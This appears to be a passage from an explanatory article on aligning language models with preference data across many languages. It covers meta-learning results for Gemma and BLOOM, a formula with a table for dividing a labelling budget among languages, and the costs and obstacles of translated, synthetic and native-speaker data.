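Some languages may never have thousands of comparisons, so Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, prepare a model to learn from very few. They first train it on comparisons in several other languages, with this loss:

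loss = average over languages of L( ω − α∇L(ω) )

Ordinary multilingual training adjusts the model's parameters, ω, to reduce L(ω), the preference loss in each language. Meta-learning reduces L(ω − α∇L(ω)), the loss that remains after one further training step in a given language. Here α is the step size and ∇L(ω) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The aim is to find a starting point from which the model can adapt quickly. The developers then tune the model on, say, 100 comparisons in the new language.

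In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model on four Romance languages and then on 100 Kannada comparisons. It beat the untuned model 78.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% after ordinary multilingual training and 59.3% after DPO on the 100 comparisons alone. The 33.4-point gain that Lin and colleagues highlight is their best result. They got it in Indonesian, using the same model and a version of the method that trains a reward model.

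Meta-learning had a much smaller advantage with BLOOM, a 7.1-billion-parameter model. After 100 French comparisons, the win rate was 59.9% with meta-learning, 58.5% with ordinary multilingual training and 52.1% with DPO alone. With 40,000 comparisons, ordinary multilingual training did better than meta-learning in all three languages tested.

The untuned models are also easy to beat. When asked in Romanian for three marketing strategies, the small Gemma model replied in English and mostly asked questions. After meta-learning, it replied in flawed Romanian with some relevant suggestions. A reward model trained on the full set of comparisons graded the answers. Most of those comparisons came from Okapi, so 100 examples from real speakers might have a different effect.

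The training doesn't require much computing, though. For BLOOM, the first stage took 23 hours on one H200 GPU, about the same as ordinary multilingual training, and each new language then took half an hour. The languages used in the first stage may not have to be related to the new one. BLOOM adapted to French about equally well whether it was first trained on Romance languages, a group that included Arabic and Vietnamese, or a group that included Chinese and Malayalam.

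### Dividing a labelling budget

A developer with money for 10,000 comparisons has to decide how many to collect in each language. One common approach is to raise each language's share of traffic to a power before dividing the budget:

nᵢ = N × pᵢᵃ / Σ pⱼᵃ

N is the total number of comparisons, pᵢ is language i's share of traffic, and a is an exponent between 0 and 1. These are the results for the six languages that WildChat's published table names:

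| Language | Share of WildChat turns | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.94% | 6,206 | 3,837 | 1,667 |
| Chinese | 13.38% | 1,568 | 1,929 | 1,667 |
| Russian | 11.61% | 1,361 | 1,797 | 1,667 |
| French | 3.42% | 401 | 975 | 1,667 |
| Spanish | 2.66% | 312 | 860 | 1,667 |
| German | 1.30% | 152 | 601 | 1,667 |

With a = 1, every conversation counts equally, and German gets 152 comparisons. With a = 0, every language counts equally, however few people use it. With a = 0.5, German gets about four times as many comparisons as with a = 1, mostly because English gets fewer.

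The choice of exponent depends on whom the developer wants to serve and on how quickly extra comparisons stop helping. Suppose the error in each language is proportional to 1/n, so that doubling the comparisons halves it, and comparisons in one language don't reduce the error in another. Then a = 0.5 gives the lowest average error over all conversations. Compared with a = 1, the average error is about 30% lower, with the error for German falling by three-quarters and the error for English rising by 62%. A developer who cares only about the average conversation could reasonably choose 0.5. A lower exponent would raise the average error to better serve people who use the smaller languages.

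Transfer between languages makes it less important how preference data is divided among them. In Dang and colleagues' RLOO experiments, training on five languages worked as well as training on 23. Languages missing from the traffic log need a guaranteed minimum amount of data, because their share is zero and stays zero when raised to any positive exponent.

### English norms, weak judges and scarce raters

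Translated comparisons may import English speakers' norms along with the text. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that ShareGPT's prompts come disproportionately from Western countries, and translation doesn't change what people asked about. MPO goes further by copying how strongly the model prefers particular answers in English. Zhao, Hu and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety rules should be the same everywhere. That is reasonable for bomb-making instructions but less so for local insults or scams, which English data may not contain.

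Native speakers can help separate global harms from local ones. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, describe how Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. A developer could translate the data about global harms and have native raters focus on the local ones.

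Synthetic comparisons have a different weakness because they inherit the judge's mistakes. Peppin and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which languages that models already handle well get good synthetic data and reliable judges, while the others get neither and fall further behind. The number of languages in a dataset is a poor measure of this gap, and *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends auditing the quality of the data in each language separately.

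A small sample would be enough to check the judge before training. If native speakers labelled 200 pairs in a language and the judge agreed with them on 85%, its true agreement rate would probably be between 80% and 90%. A sample that size would also easily reveal a judge that did no better than chance, as Shen and colleagues' reward model seemed to do in low-resource languages.

If three native raters judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers, at five minutes per judgment, the work would take 2,500 hours. At the $28 to $90 an hour that Meta's raters earned, this would cost $70,000 to $225,000 per language. A leading AI company could easily afford that for dozens of languages, but few university groups could afford it for one.

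Money doesn't remove every obstacle to collecting data. Some Aya volunteers dropped out of video meetings because of power cuts, and 46% of the project's website users were on mobile browsers. The organisers couldn't post thank-you gifts to contributors in Somalia, Yemen and Palestine. Peppin and colleagues, who work at Cohere and its research lab, conclude from this experience that combining human, translated and synthetic data is better than relying on human annotation alone. They think the extra volume is worth the loss of quality for rare languages.

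Olofsson (2026) objects in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* that adding data "is not the same as including communities". The Singlish study took a mixed approach. Singaporeans wrote the posts, so the model learned from real local language, but GPT-4o, rather than Singaporeans, decided how a chatbot should respond to them.
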